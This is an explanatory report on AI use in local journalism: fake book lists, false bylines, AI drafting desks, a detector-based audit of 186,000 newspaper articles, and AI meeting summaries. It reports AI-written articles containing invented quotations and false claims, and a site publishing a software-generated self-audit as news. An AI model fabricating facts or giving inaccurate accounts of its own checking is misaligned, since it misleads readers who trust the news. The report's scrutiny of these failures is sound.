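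A search for almost any of the invented titles would have exposed the problem. Nobody at the companies involved seems to have searched, perhaps because each company assumed the previous one had. The Inquirer's publisher, Lisa Hughes, said its newsroom had not been involved in the supplement and called the use of AI "a violation of our own internal policies and a serious breach", according to Axios' *Philadelphia Inquirer prints summer reading list full of AI-generated fake titles* (2025). This clears the reporters, but readers received the supplement with their newspaper and would reasonably have expected the paper's rules to apply to it.

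Both papers apologized, and Hughes acknowledged the error within a week after the Inquirer printed it. Surrey Speak never admitted that its story about a mayoral candidate was false. One likely reason for the difference is that an established paper has subscribers it doesn't want to lose.

Invented quotations have also appeared in ordinary local news stories. The Mill mentions a Wyoming paper that published AI-generated quotations in 2024, including some falsely attributed to the state's governor. A story from a paper's own newsroom is safer only if someone checks its quotations against what people said.

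### Old bylines on new stories in New Jersey

At centraljersey.com, the name of an established news organization no longer guarantees that the credited reporter wrote the story. The site has been the online home of several regional papers, including the *Princeton Packet*, which dates from 1786. Steven Bassin, a sports reporter who left almost four years ago, found his name on an October 2026 story about the soccer player Lionel Messi. "I, clear as day, didn't write this story," Bassin told Binswanger and Comber-Wilen, the Billy Penn reporters who investigated the site.

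Andrew Martins last wrote for the papers in 2018, but a July 2026 story about the stock market carried his byline. Ken Downey Jr., who left nearly seven years ago, had a mostly accurate biography on the site, next to a photograph of a different man of about the same age in similar glasses. Mark Rosman is an older white man, but the photograph on his page showed a younger Black man.

A false byline that uses a real journalist's name is harder to detect than Sofia Delgado's at the South Florida Standard, because a reader who looks up Downey will find a journalist with a long career, now at the public broadcaster WHYY. A search for Delgado finds almost nothing. The risk was more immediate for Martins, who was looking for work in journalism, because an editor checking his recent work could have found an article he had never seen.

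None of Martins's four award-winning articles was still on the site, and most of his other work was gone too. Newspaper archives are often the only detailed record of what a small town's council did ten years ago. The stories published under the former reporters' names, about Messi and the Dow Jones index, had no obvious connection to central New Jersey. They would make sense as a way to attract search traffic from anywhere.

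Kennedy treats the sites as AI-generated and notes that some copied Billy Penn's wording almost exactly. The false bylines don't prove that software wrote the stories, since a person could also put someone else's name on an article. Deck filed the investigation under "zombie sites", a term for publications that continue under an old name after the original newsroom has gone.

The Plain Dealer and centraljersey.com can look alike to a reader because both have a familiar title and put a real reporter's name on an article that software may have written. In Cleveland, the reporter supplied the notes, approved the draft and can correct it. Bassin, whose name was on the centraljersey.com story, couldn't do any of this and didn't know the story existed.

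### Does the time saved go to reporting?

Quinn and Newsquest both defend AI drafting by pointing to the reporting it makes possible, while their critics expect it to lead to more stories or fewer jobs. The evidence so far is mostly testimony from people with a stake in the outcome.

Atassi made the most specific claim, telling CJR that reporters were producing as many stories a week as before and had gained a day in the field. Drown, for example, spent time at the kitchen tables of Lorain County farmers who feared losing their land because the state had been quietly buying up farmland for industry. That reporting is better than rewriting press releases, but an example chosen by an editor doesn't show what reporters usually do with the extra day.

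The quota of four stories a day makes it harder to believe that reporters often have a whole day free. In an eight-hour day, they have two hours for each story, including interviews and travel. A reporter can manage this if three of the stories are based on press releases, but can't spend many afternoons interviewing people in their homes for the fourth. Output may be no higher than before if these reporters were already filing about four stories a day.

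Newman's time has to be subtracted from the time the reporters save. If four reporters each save a day a week, they save four days, but Newman works five. The paper would need a fifth reporter on the scheme just to make up for Newman's hours. This comparison is a little unfair to the desk, because Newman also does some editing that somebody else would otherwise have to do.

The same calculation for Newsquest is more favorable. Its 36 AI-assisted reporters work about 270 hours a day, assuming seven and a half hours each. If they save each of 600 colleagues half an hour a day on press releases, the company gains 300 hours. That saving is plausible, but it is only slightly better than hiring 36 ordinary reporters to go out and report. Newsquest's 2026 advertisement also emphasized "delivering even more digital news" and increasing the audience, which suggests that some of the gain goes into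 publishing more.

Before it set up the rewrite desk, the Plain Dealer had adopted AI tools to search for stories, give feedback on editing and help with first drafts. The tools turned up more stories than the newsroom expected, and reporters ended up typing more than ever. Quinn created the desk partly to fix this, and says he aims neither to raise output nor to cut staff. But as the software gets better at finding stories, the newsroom has more of them to report.

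The paper also has a financial reason to publish more. Quinn said articles that an AI tool made from its reporters' podcasts drew more than 10 million page views in 2025. At $5 per thousand views, the rate assumed earlier for other sites, that is about $50,000, perhaps enough to pay a junior reporter. This is a benefit if the money goes to a reporter, and the software at least reuses the paper's own journalism.

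The Plain Dealer's owner, Advance Local, has published more than 17,000 articles promoting gambling and prediction markets on its sites across the country in under five years, or at least nine a day. The count comes from an analysis by the journalist Judd Legum that CJR discussed. It shows that the company will publish large amounts of poor material when that is profitable, though it doesn't show how the Cleveland newsroom uses the time it saves.

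The evidence that AI drafting leads to job cuts is no stronger. The Plain Dealer lost most of its staff over a period that began in the 1990s, long before it used a language model. Herrmann estimated, in evidence to a UK Parliament committee, that Britain's three largest local publishers went from roughly 9,000 journalists in 2007 to about 3,000, and he blamed lost advertising. These cuts explain why publishers want the software, but they don't show how it affects jobs. A paper that keeps its staff for the first few months is also weak evidence that jobs are safe. The pressure will come in the next bad year, when an owner could keep the output of four stories a day but end the reporters' day in the field.

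Both publishers could settle much of this from their own archives. The Medill researchers judged Patch's sites by how many of their latest stories contained original reporting. Quinn could do the same for Lorain County, comparing the months before and after January 2026. Quinn could also count how many people each story quoted, because reporters should be talking to more people if they really have an extra day a week.

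## An audit of 186,000 newspaper articles

The Plain Dealer and Newsquest have talked openly about using AI to write articles, but most newspapers say nothing about it. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), a team led by the University of Maryland, therefore looked for signs of AI in the articles themselves. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, they collected 186,507 articles from the websites of 1,528 American newspapers between June 15 and September 15, 2025. They ran each one through Pangram, an AI-text detector that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text.

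Pangram classed 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and about 4% as mixed, together 17,059 articles, or 9.1% of the total. The researchers posted a first version of the study in October 2025 and published the final one in July 2026 at the annual conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

### Which papers had the most AI text

Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles at papers with a print circulation below 100,000, compared with 1.7% at larger papers. But the typical small paper published little AI text. Russell and colleagues calculated a share for each paper, and the median was just under 3% for the 750 smaller papers and just under 2% for the 24 larger ones. The average for the smaller papers was higher, at 8.5%, because some of them published a great deal. One title on the study's list, the *Argonaut*, was an entirely machine-written newspaper whose reporters were AI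 personas.

The division by size is also rough. The circulation figures date mostly from 2019, count only printed copies and cover only 55% of the articles.

The sample is also incomplete, because the researchers started with 6,175 newspaper web addresses and kept only the quarter that had a working RSS feed, an automatic list of new articles that software can read. This left out papers that publish only in print, and it is hard to say how that biases the result. A weekly that can't maintain a website may not use AI at all, or may rely on it to fill its pages. The study would also have missed the summer reading list of invented books if it had appeared only in a printed supplement.

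Weather articles were flagged most often, at 27.7%, followed by science and technology at 16.1% and health at 11.7%. However, weather made up less than 1% of all articles, so only about 400 weather articles were flagged. Crime and justice had a low rate, 5.2%, but the subject was covered so often that more than 1,000 of its articles were flagged. Mistakes in crime and justice stories are the most likely to hurt a named person.

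Newspaper chains differed even more. Pangram flagged AI text in more than 15% of articles at Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media but less than 1% at Hearst. It flagged Boone articles on many subjects, including 68% of those on science and technology and 56% of those on lifestyle and leisure. At Advance Publications, which owns cleveland.com, it flagged 81% of weather articles. The study ended about four months before the Plain Dealer set up its rewrite desk, so it does not measure the desk's output.

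Accounts of the study give different figures for Boone. The University of Maryland's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed*, which describes the first version, lists Boone at 20.9% and Advance second at 13.4%. CherryRoad is above 15% in the final version, so its figure must have been lower in the first. Newspapers change hands often, and the final version uses ownership records from November 2025, a month after the first version came out, so the researchers probably reassigned some papers to different owners. "More than 15%" is therefore the better figure for Boone.

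### Articles in Spanish and other languages

Pangram flagged 8.0% of articles in English and 31.0% of those in other languages, most of which were in Spanish. One possible reason is that small bilingual outlets translate their articles by machine, as Nota News did with Google Translate.

To test this, Russell and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4.1, translate 300 of the English articles into 12 languages, then ran the translations through Pangram. Translation caused Pangram to miss AI text far more often than it caused Pangram to flag human text. Of the 100 articles that Pangram had classed as human in English, it flagged four in Spanish. If every Spanish article in the study had been a machine translation of a story by a human reporter, Pangram should have flagged roughly 4% of them, well below 31%.

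This makes it likely that many Spanish-language articles started out as AI text, or that software rewrote them while translating them. But other translation tools may behave differently from GPT-4.1. Pangram's documentation for a later version also lists AI translations as outside the detector's scope, according to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026). The gap between languages is therefore less certain than the gap between chains.

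### How an AI-text detector works

Pangram is a neural network trained on many pairs of texts. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, call the method "hard negative mining with synthetic mirrors". A person wrote the first text in each pair, such as a 400-word report on a school board meeting. A language model then wrote the second, the synthetic mirror, on the same subject, at the same length and in a similar style. Because both texts cover the same subject, the network has to learn to distinguish them by patterns in wording and sentence structure.

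The developers then run the network on a large collection of human texts and find those it wrongly marks as AI, called hard negatives. They create mirrors of these texts, add both to the training material and train the network again. This teaches it about the human writing that most resembles a model's.

Pangram splits an article into segments, scores each one and combines the scores into a label. Readers can sometimes notice the writing habits it relies on. One reporter in the study used more than 11 times as many em dashes in the flagged articles as in the others.

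A detector can miss AI text, especially if a person has edited it or another program has reworded it. It can also flag human writing by mistake, and the share of human texts it wrongly flags is its false positive rate. This rate depends on the kind of text. In *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, Pangram reports a rate for its own detector of 0.001% for news articles and 0.23% for recipes. Short passages are harder to judge because they contain fewer clues.

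### How many of the flagged articles could be mistakes

At a false positive rate of 0.001%, Pangram would wrongly flag about two of the 186,507 articles if people had written them all. That rate comes from the company that sells the detector, so higher rates are also worth testing.

Jabarian and Imas (2025) independently tested Pangram and three other detectors in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. According to Chicago Booth, their business school, they took about 2,000 human passages, including news articles, and had four language models write similar ones. Pangram's false positive rate was 0.08%. Russell and colleagues also checked Pangram on 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, hardly any of which could have been written with ChatGPT. It flagged five, or 0.10%.

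| False positive rate | Basis | Most human articles wrongly flagged | Share left after removing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | Pangram's own tests on news | 2 | 9.1% |
| 0.08% | Jabarian and Imas | 150 | 9.1% |
| 0.10% | Opinion articles from before ChatGPT | 190 | 9.0% |
| 1% | Deliberately pessimistic | 1,900 | 8.1% |

If Pangram wrongly flagged 1% of human-written articles, false positives would account for at most about 1,900 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles. The true rate is probably lower, because Pangram flagged less than 1% of all articles at Hearst's papers. Even if nobody at those papers had used AI, the false positive rate there would have been under 1%.

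False positives can't explain the gap between small and large papers either. Subtracting one percentage point from each group's rate to account for them would leave 8.3% for small papers and 0.7% for large ones, which would make the ratio between them larger.

The articles that Pangram missed pull the estimate the other way. Statisticians can allow for both kinds of error with a formula known as the Rogan-Gladen correction. The flagged share consists of the AI articles that the detector catches plus the human ones that it wrongly flags. Rearranging this gives:

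true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (share of AI texts caught − false positive rate)

Suppose Pangram caught 90% of AI articles and had a false positive rate of 0.1%. The true share would be (9.1 − 0.1) ÷ (90 − 0.1), or 10%. With a false positive rate of 1%, the true share would equal the measured 9.1%, because the two kinds of error cancel out. According to Pangram's *Is AI Writing the News?*, the detector missed at most 0.33% of AI-written news in the Chicago test. But those texts came straight from a model, and Pangram may well miss a larger share of AI drafts that a reporter has revised.

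Detector errors matter more when the measured share is small. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) used a different detector on three Turkish news outlets and estimated that a language model had rewritten or revised about 2.5% of their articles since 2023. A detector that wrongly flagged 2.5% of human articles would give the same result even if nobody had used AI. The American figure is more reliable because it is about 90 times the false positive rate the researchers measured on the older opinion articles.

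#### A second detector and ten reporters

Russell and colleagues also compared Pangram with GPTZero, another commercial detector, on 500 articles that Pangram had classed as human and 500 that it had classed as AI-generated. The detectors agreed on 88.2% of the articles overall, but on 98% of the human group and only 78.4% of the AI group. GPTZero classed the other 108 articles in the AI group as human. The researchers suggest that the detectors treat mixed texts differently, but this doesn't explain the disagreement very well, because they counted GPTZero's "mixed" verdicts as AI.

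Even so, GPTZero would probably have produced a similar national share, though it would have classified thousands of individual articles differently. If it flagged 78.4% of the 17,059 articles Pangram flagged and 2% of the rest, the total would be about 16,800, or 9.0%. This assumes that GPTZero would flag articles Pangram labeled mixed at the same rate as those labeled AI-generated, which the researchers did not test.

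The study's most convincing check follows ten reporters who had several flagged articles in 2025. Nine of them had about ten years' experience or more. The researchers collected 20,132 of the reporters' articles, going back to before ChatGPT's release. Pangram flagged almost none of the early ones, then 15.7% in 2023, 36.1% in 2024 and 40.4% in 2025. If these reporters had a style that the detector mistakes for AI, it should have flagged their old articles too. The most prolific reporter had 519 of 576 articles flagged in 2025. None of the ten told readers about using AI, and none replied to the researchers' emails.

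Two of the study's eight authors, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, work for Pangram and wrote its technical report, and the University of Maryland lists two more as affiliated with the company. Pangram benefits from any study that shows its product being used on a worrying problem. But the team has published its data, so a critic could run the same articles through a competitor's detector.

#### Accusing an individual writer

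A detector accurate enough to estimate the national share of AI-generated articles can still be a poor basis for accusing an individual writer. If a newsroom published 5,000 articles a year without using AI, a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean that Pangram wrongly flagged about five of them. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, reported for NPR on writers who say editors' detection tools flagged them wrongly.

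Mintz (2026), in *AI detectors become must-have software for anyone working in journalism*, describes a more careful approach. Mintz edits a small nonprofit news outlet and has run job applications, freelance pitches and statements from town governments through Pangram, usually after noticing something odd in the writing. Mintz doesn't always act on the result. Checking only texts that already show some sign of AI makes a false accusation less likely.

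### Mixed articles, press releases and quotations

The 9.1% figure does not show what the AI did in each article. Pangram could class an article as mixed whether a reporter asked a chatbot to smooth two clumsy paragraphs or wrote two paragraphs and had the chatbot write the other ten.

A mixed article may be partly AI text, or it may be one that Pangram could not classify with confidence. Pangram gives short texts a single score, with labels such as "possibly AI" and "likely AI", and the researchers counted these as mixed. The 5.2% that Pangram classed as AI-generated is a better estimate of how many articles were machine-written.

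An article can also be flagged when no one at the newspaper used AI, because local papers often reprint press releases and many companies now write theirs with a chatbot. In *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written*, an analysis for Pangram, Aerts (2026) found AI text in 48% of the June 2026 releases on PR Newswire, the largest American distributor. The share was about a quarter a year earlier, when the newspaper study began. An editor who reprinted one of these releases would have published AI text, perhaps without knowing it.

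Russell and colleagues also checked long quotations separately and found that 1,376 articles contained at least one that looked AI-generated. Pangram had classed more than 970 of those articles as human-written. The *Calexico Chronicle* in California, for example, ran a human-written story about a grant for trees and shade at local schools, with a quotation about "healthier, more sustainable learning environments" that a chatbot had probably written. Some of these cases will be errors, since even long quotations give a detector little text. But Mintz also found AI text in official statements about a disputed data center in Massachusetts, and asked how anyone could tell whose views they expressed.

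### False claims in machine-written articles

Russell and colleagues fact-checked 100 articles Pangram classed as AI-generated and 100 it classed as human. They found at least one false claim in 41 of the AI-generated articles and 5 of the human ones. These counts are the basis for their finding, repeated in the conference proceedings abstract (Russell et al., 2026), that AI-generated articles were 8.2 times as likely to contain "hallucinated" claims.

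Typical errors were invented quotations, wrong statistics and wrong dates. The *Suncoast News* in Florida quoted an official at a board of commissioners meeting as saying, "We're not trying to silence anyone." That quotation and most of the others in the article do not appear in the transcript, although many resemble things that people at the meeting did say. The *Santa Fe Reporter* reported that a program would expire in 2030, but the correct year was 2027. The *Advocate-Messenger*, which prints twice a week, published an article about its own history that said it printed five days a week.

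Everyone who works at the paper knows enough to catch the last mistake, so either no one read the article before it went online, or someone read it without paying attention.

The exact ratio is uncertain because only five of the human articles contained a false claim. Chance alone could easily have produced a ratio as low as 3 or as high as 20. The 41% is more certain, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The paper does not describe matching the two groups by subject or hiding Pangram's labels from the fact-checkers, who may look harder for mistakes in an article they know is AI-generated.

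The test also can't separate fabricated claims from other errors, because the researchers could not see what source material each reporter had given the model. One example, from the *Los Angeles Sentinel*, reads "We know that 52 percent of adult women across this country are on Medicaid." The right figure is 19%, but the sentence sounds like something a speaker said at an event, so the model may have copied the speaker's mistake.

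None of this comes close to accounting for the difference between 41% and 5%. But it does mean the result measures how reliable these articles were when they reached readers, rather than how often models invent things. Many of the articles may have had little or no checking. The test also left out mixed articles, so it provides little evidence about papers where reporters supply the facts and correct the draft.

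Human-written articles still account for most of the errors because there are many more of them. If the rates in the test held for the whole collection, about 4,000 AI-generated articles and roughly 8,500 human-written ones contained a false claim. At these rates, AI-generated articles would account for most of the errors once they made up more than 11% of the total, about twice their share in 2025.

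### How often papers disclose AI use

To see whether readers could have known that AI was used, Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, for any mention of AI. Seven articles (3.5%) mentioned it. They also looked for a public AI policy on each paper's website. Twelve papers had a policy allowing AI, two had a policy banning it, and 186 had none. The study's figure of 94% of publishers not disclosing AI use evidently refers to these policies, since it matches the 188 papers that either had no policy or banned AI. A policy page is useful, but readers cannot learn from it which articles a model wrote.

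Many accounts of the study say instead that 5 articles out of 100 disclosed AI use. That figure comes from the first version and remains in the abstract in the conference proceedings, although the researchers later doubled the sample. Nearly all the flagged articles in both samples lacked a disclosure, so the choice of figure makes little difference. According to Pangram, the few disclosures in the first sample were all on weather forecasts, air-quality alerts and similar reports. AI use is least likely to matter in articles of this kind.

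Taking one article from each paper may understate how many AI articles carry a label. Press Gazette points out that some of the owners with the highest AI use disclose it for certain kinds of article. If a chain publishes hundreds of labeled weather reports, a sample like this will include very few of them.

A missing label isn't always a failure. Few readers would expect a label for grammar corrections, and the flagged articles included mixed ones where AI may have done nothing more. Editors also can't disclose AI use in a press release if they don't know about it. The study recommends that newspapers state publicly which uses they allow without a label, which need a label and which they ban.

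The two papers with bans, the *New York Post* and the *Michigan Daily*, each had a flagged article in the sample. The *Michigan Daily*, a student newspaper, says it can fire staff members who use AI to produce content. A detector's label would not be enough evidence to fire someone, since the AI text could have come from a guest writer or a quotation.

Guest writers account for much of the AI text in national newspapers. The researchers also examined 44,803 opinion articles from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post*. In the summer of 2025, Pangram flagged 4.5% of the opinion articles and 0.7% of news articles. Politicians, executives and scientists wrote many of the flagged pieces, while the papers' long-standing columnists wrote almost none.

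### The share since summer 2025

AI News Audit's *Updates* (2026), on the project's website, reports that the researchers have extended the data to June 12, 2026, and rescored all the articles with a newer version of Pangram. The newer version catches more AI text in long articles and in text that another program has reworded, as *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) explains. If the older articles had not been rescored, this improvement in detection could have been mistaken for a rise in AI use. The update gives no new overall share for news, so the 9.1% from summer 2025 is still the project's latest published figure.

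The share of articles written by AI may have risen since then. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) compared detectors on 1,000 American news and opinion articles from November 10 and 11, 2026, and Pangram classed 18.8% of them as AI, about twice the earlier share. The two shares are only loosely comparable, because the later test used a newer version of Pangram, included opinion articles and was designed to measure detectors rather than newspapers. Claude Fable 5.2, a general-purpose language model, agreed with Pangram on 97.6% of the articles, so the labels do not seem to be a quirk of one company's software.

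*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) describes another recent study that supports the finding about local outlets. Researchers ran several detectors on more than 40,000 news articles and found that local and college outlets had adopted AI most aggressively, and that articles in local media were becoming more alike in style.

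## Automated newsletters and summaries of public meetings

The best argument for machine-written local news is that it can cover meetings no reporter would attend. Such a summary doesn't copy another outlet's story or take its readers, and residents who would never watch a three-hour video may read a short email. Nota had planned to use meeting videos too, but its editors mostly rewrote other people's articles. Several other companies do summarize meetings, and Civic Sunlight in Maine was one of the first.

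### Civic Sunlight and the Midcoast Villager

Tom Cochran and David Mortlock, who had moved to the Maine coast, started Civic Sunlight in 2024 because they couldn't keep up with their town's government. CJR's *The Rise of AI Local News* (2025) describes their free newsletters, which software writes from council meetings. Each one summarizes the main topics and links to the relevant moments in the meeting video.

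In the Concord Monitor's *You can get a local news-ish product built entirely by A.I* (2024), Cochran recalled asking officials in Belfast, Maine, whether reporters covered the town council. They told him that four had 25 years earlier, two or three had 15 years earlier, and none did by then. He also said that adding a meeting to a newsletter costs about $25.

The founders first gave transcripts to ChatGPT, but the results were full of errors, so they built a chain of eight language models. Even then, the newsletter for Concord, New Hampshire, reported in November 2024 that the city council had approved funding for Memorial Field and a library activity center. The council had only discussed the field, and had funded the center years before. The *Monitor*'s city reporter, who covered the meeting, thought the software lacked the background to make sense of the discussion and had made something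 up. The mistake was noticed because Concord still has a newspaper with a reporter at council meetings, but it might have gone uncorrected in Belfast.

Cochran told CJR that the newsletters were typically 90 to 95% accurate. If he meant individual statements, a newsletter with 20 of them would contain one or two errors. He decided this was not accurate enough for a product aimed at the public, and the company began working with the *Midcoast Villager*, a weekly formed from four older outlets.

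The *Villager* covers 43 towns in two counties, some of them on islands. Its reporters read Civic Sunlight's summaries to find stories, but the paper doesn't publish the summaries. Deputy editor Alex Seitz-Wald says a summary is "just the first step" before reporters make calls and check facts (Kennedy, 2025, *The New York Times discovers Maine's Midcoast Villager*).

If each of the 43 towns has one board that meets twice a month for two hours, attending all of the roughly 1,030 meetings would take one reporter a full working year, not counting travel or writing. At $25 each, the summaries would cost about $26,000, perhaps half a junior reporter's pay. Seitz-Wald said the paper never had the staff to cover all these towns and never would, so without summaries, most of these meetings would realistically get no coverage.

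The newsletters for residents have grown less than the founders hoped, if they have grown at all. In December 2024 they covered 24 places in Maine, two in New Hampshire and a handful in five other states. Five months later CJR counted about 20 towns and just over 1,000 sign-ups, about 50 per town. The two counts may not include the same places. By March 2026, CJR's *Hyperlocal AI with a Million Subscribers* (2026) described the *Villager*'s partner as a startup developing a meeting-summary tool for newsrooms.

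Larger news organizations have built similar tools for their own reporters. Hearst's system, Assembly, transcribed 13,119 hours of government meetings in a year (O'Rourke, *Hearst's new tool harnesses AI to expand local news coverage*). Listening to them all would keep more than six people busy full-time. Assembly emails reporters when a chosen keyword comes up, and the reporters call sources and check the facts (Online News Association, *San Francisco Chronicle Excellence in AI Innovation*). The broadcaster Connecticut Public has a monitoring tool that sends its reporters up to three possible stories from each meeting. Local Media Association's *How Connecticut Public used AI to uncover more local stories* (2026) stresses that the aim was never to have software write the news.

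### From the recording to the email

The software needs a recording it can find, so a board that posts nothing gets no coverage from any of these tools. Connecticut Public's monitor currently works only with meetings that towns put on YouTube. Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, collected more than 25,000 council meetings from 115 California cities and found that relying on YouTube would have left out many towns and meetings, so they also had to search the cities' own websites.

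Speech-recognition software then turns the sound into text. Civic Sunlight's system misheard Megunticook Lake as "Megunticock", and the misspelling went out in a newsletter. Langer, a journalist who writes the newsletter News Machines, reports that misspelled names are the most common error at Locunity, a California company that covers about 100 local jurisdictions. Locunity reduces these errors by giving its software a list of speakers before the meeting. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) notes that language models can also repair some transcription errors from context. But they can't repair a misheard number if both it and the correct number are plausible.

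Next, the software has to identify the speakers. One program separates the voices and labels them speaker 1, speaker 2 and so on. A language model then searches the transcript for names, for example where the clerk calls the next person to the microphone. A resident who takes notes at meetings complains in City Bureau's *Many Organizations Are Using AI Coverage* (2026) that council members often don't introduce themselves.

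Martin and Venugopal checked this step by having two assistants label 1,300 speakers by hand. In 960 cases both the assistants and the model found a name, and the surnames matched 74% of the time. Many mismatches were minor, such as a variant spelling, but in 125 cases, or 13%, the model gave a completely different name, usually one that appeared elsewhere in the transcript. The assistants, like the model, worked from transcripts, so some of the mistakes may be theirs. Langer gives a similar figure for Locunity, whose software attributes about one quotation in ten to the wrong person. Such errors could mislead voters, for example by giving a council member an opponent's words. A human editor checks names, quotations and numbers before publication.

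The Concord error shows that software can also get decisions wrong. In the California meetings, councils voted on only 43% of the issues they discussed, so a system that treats discussion as approval would often be wrong. When councils voted, only about 1% of motions failed and 87% of votes were unanimous. A system that reported every vote as a unanimous yes would have a good accuracy score but get all the contested decisions wrong, and those are usually the ones residents most want to know about.

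Someone should read AI-generated text before it goes out. On December 29, 2025, Citizen Portal, a site that publishes AI summaries of meetings, ran an article about Winter Harbor, Maine, titled *Content eligibility flag* (2025). Its entire text was an internal check confirming that the town's minutes were suitable for an article. The site also published *Audit of generated articles vs. transcript (categories)* (2025), a software-generated statement that the drafts strictly followed the minutes. Both articles carried a notice that AI makes mistakes. Any editor who opened either one would have seen that it wasn't a news story.

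### Choosing what to keep

At 150 words a minute, a three-hour meeting produces 27,000 words. A 300-word summary is about 1% as long. It can hold somewhat more than 1% of the content because people repeat themselves in meetings, but it still has to leave out nearly everything. So does a reporter's 600-word story, which is about 2% as long as the meeting. Choosing what to keep is an editorial decision, whether a reporter or software makes it.

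Suppose a council spends 50 minutes discussing a plan for 90 houses, mostly arguing about traffic. The town engineer says there is enough water, then takes about four seconds to add, "That assumes the second well is back in service by spring." A reporter who covered the contamination of that well last year would probably lead with the remark. A model that has only the transcript may treat it as a technical detail and write that the council approved the houses after residents raised concerns about traffic. A fact-checker comparing that summary with the transcript would find nothing to correct.

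When a person speaks in a meeting can also affect whether a summary includes their remarks. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that language models under-represented people who spoke in the middle of a debate. The models also treated speakers differently depending on their language and party, and Claude models in particular covered left-of-center speakers more fully. A more structured way of summarizing largely fixed the under-representation of mid-debate speakers but not the differences by language and party. In a council meeting, the people under-represented might be those who spoke at a mid-meeting public hearing on a zoning change.

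One solution is to have a person choose the highlights. See Gov, which the *Illinois Times* uses, transcribes and summarizes meetings but requires this step for its short videos, according to the Reynolds Journalism Institute's *New tool combines AI, human judgment to create video highlights*.

Locunity's choices also matter because its paying customers are mostly advocacy groups, including both labor unions and the companies they negotiate with. Jonathan Bash, Locunity's chief executive, argues that bias would be bad for business when both sides are customers, but admits that deciding how much space to give a topic carries editorial weight. His argument is reasonable for disputes with a customer on each side, but the business incentive gives less protection to residents who care about the second well, because they probably don't have an organization that subscribes.

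### Tests of accuracy

*I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (CJR, 2025) describes a test of four chatbots by Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, and a team of researchers and journalists. They gave the chatbots minutes and transcripts of public meetings from Cleveland; Clayton County, Georgia; and Long Beach, New York. Three prompts asked for summaries of about 200 words and three for about 500. The team ran each prompt five times to see how much the answers varied, then compared the resulting 120 summaries of each meeting with summaries written by people.

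Three of the four chatbots, all but Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote better short summaries than the human writers, with more facts and almost no fabricated claims. Their long summaries were much worse, with only about half the facts in the human versions and more fabrications. ChatGPT-4o did best overall, with consistently less than 1% of its facts wrong or invented.

Part of the gap in the long summaries may come from differences in judgment, since two people wouldn't choose exactly the same facts either. But the human writers spent three to four hours on each summary, while the chatbots took about a minute, so the humans may have found more facts. Schellmann recommended using short summaries for background, with a person checking the facts, and not publishing the long ones.

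Newer models leave out less. In *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline*, Zhong, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested three OpenAI models on a set of meetings that included 34 city council meetings. The researchers work for Cisco, whose Webex software summarizes meetings. GPT-4.1-mini covered 78% of the points in a reference list and GPT-5.1 covered 90%. But accuracy hardly changed, with 70% of GPT-4.1-mini's claims and 69% of GPT-5.1's judged correct.

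Taken literally, that would mean nearly a third of the statements in these summaries were wrong, which is hard to reconcile with Schellmann's result. The method probably explains the difference. Two language models wrote the reference lists and then scored the summaries against them, so a true statement could count as inaccurate if it was missing from the list. The 70% is therefore probably too low. The improvement in coverage is more believable, though it too depends on which points the models selected as important. GPT-5.1 is a year old, and current models may well do better on both measures.

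Both tests started with text, so neither would catch a misheard lake or a wrong figure in the transcript. The experience of Coastside News, which publishes two local papers south of San Francisco, gives some idea of how well the whole process works. Coastside runs Locunity's reports in a section called "Coastie", clearly labeled as AI-generated, and discloses that two of its directors have invested in Locunity. By the time Langer wrote about it, Coastside had published several dozen reports and found one substantive error, which involved a calculation and a misidentified speaker. But it checks the reports mostly by correcting the spelling of names and otherwise relies on readers who attended the meetings, so it has probably missed some errors in reports on meetings that none of its readers attended.

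Links to the source make summaries much faster to check. Civilio, a service for newsrooms and researchers, links every claim to a time in the transcript or a page in a document, according to INN's *Civilio*. The New Jersey Civic Information Consortium is helping to set up a statewide version for residents. With these links, a reader who doubts a vote count can check it in a minute instead of watching the whole meeting. The links don't help a reader notice what a summary leaves out, such as the engineer's remark about the well.

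Official minutes offer another check on a newsletter, but some towns now use AI to produce those as well. *AI helps Lyndeborough achieve faster transparency* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that Lyndeborough, New Hampshire, saved $12,000 this way and gets its minutes out faster. Those savings matter to a small town, but if the clerk and a newsletter both use speech recognition on the same poor recording, they may get the same figure wrong, and a resident who compares them will conclude that it is right.

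### Patch's newsletters and the Good Daily network

Patch has reached far more people by summarizing what others have already published. When a reader enters a zip code, the software starts a newsletter for that community, even for a single subscriber. By March 2026 the newsletters, called PatchAM, covered 14,000 communities and had nearly a million subscribers. Most of these newsletters consist of briefs, and Medill's researchers chose not to count them as local news sources.

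Warren St. John, Patch's chief executive, told the Columbia Journalism Review that the PatchAM newsletter was "a utility" and "not the high church of journalism". It consists largely of aggregated news, event listings and posts from Nextdoor, a social network for neighbors. Patch previously paid people to compile similar newsletters on a much smaller scale, but ended that program in 2023 because it wasn't viable.

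One issue for Frederick, Maryland, led with the public meeting of an obscure panel on domestic violence. Others took items from a high school newspaper and from a national outlet that happened to mention the city. CJR's reporter, who lives there, found nothing from the *Frederick News-Post*, which publishes six days a week. St. John said the omission was unintentional. He also said that the newsletters try to avoid niche or divisive subjects such as local politics. This is a much bigger limitation, because people who rely on PatchAM may hear about the Greek food festival but not about a disputed school budget.

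Readers tell Patch several times a week that it has sent them news about the wrong Springfield. The newsletter carries Patch's name, so they know whom to complain to.

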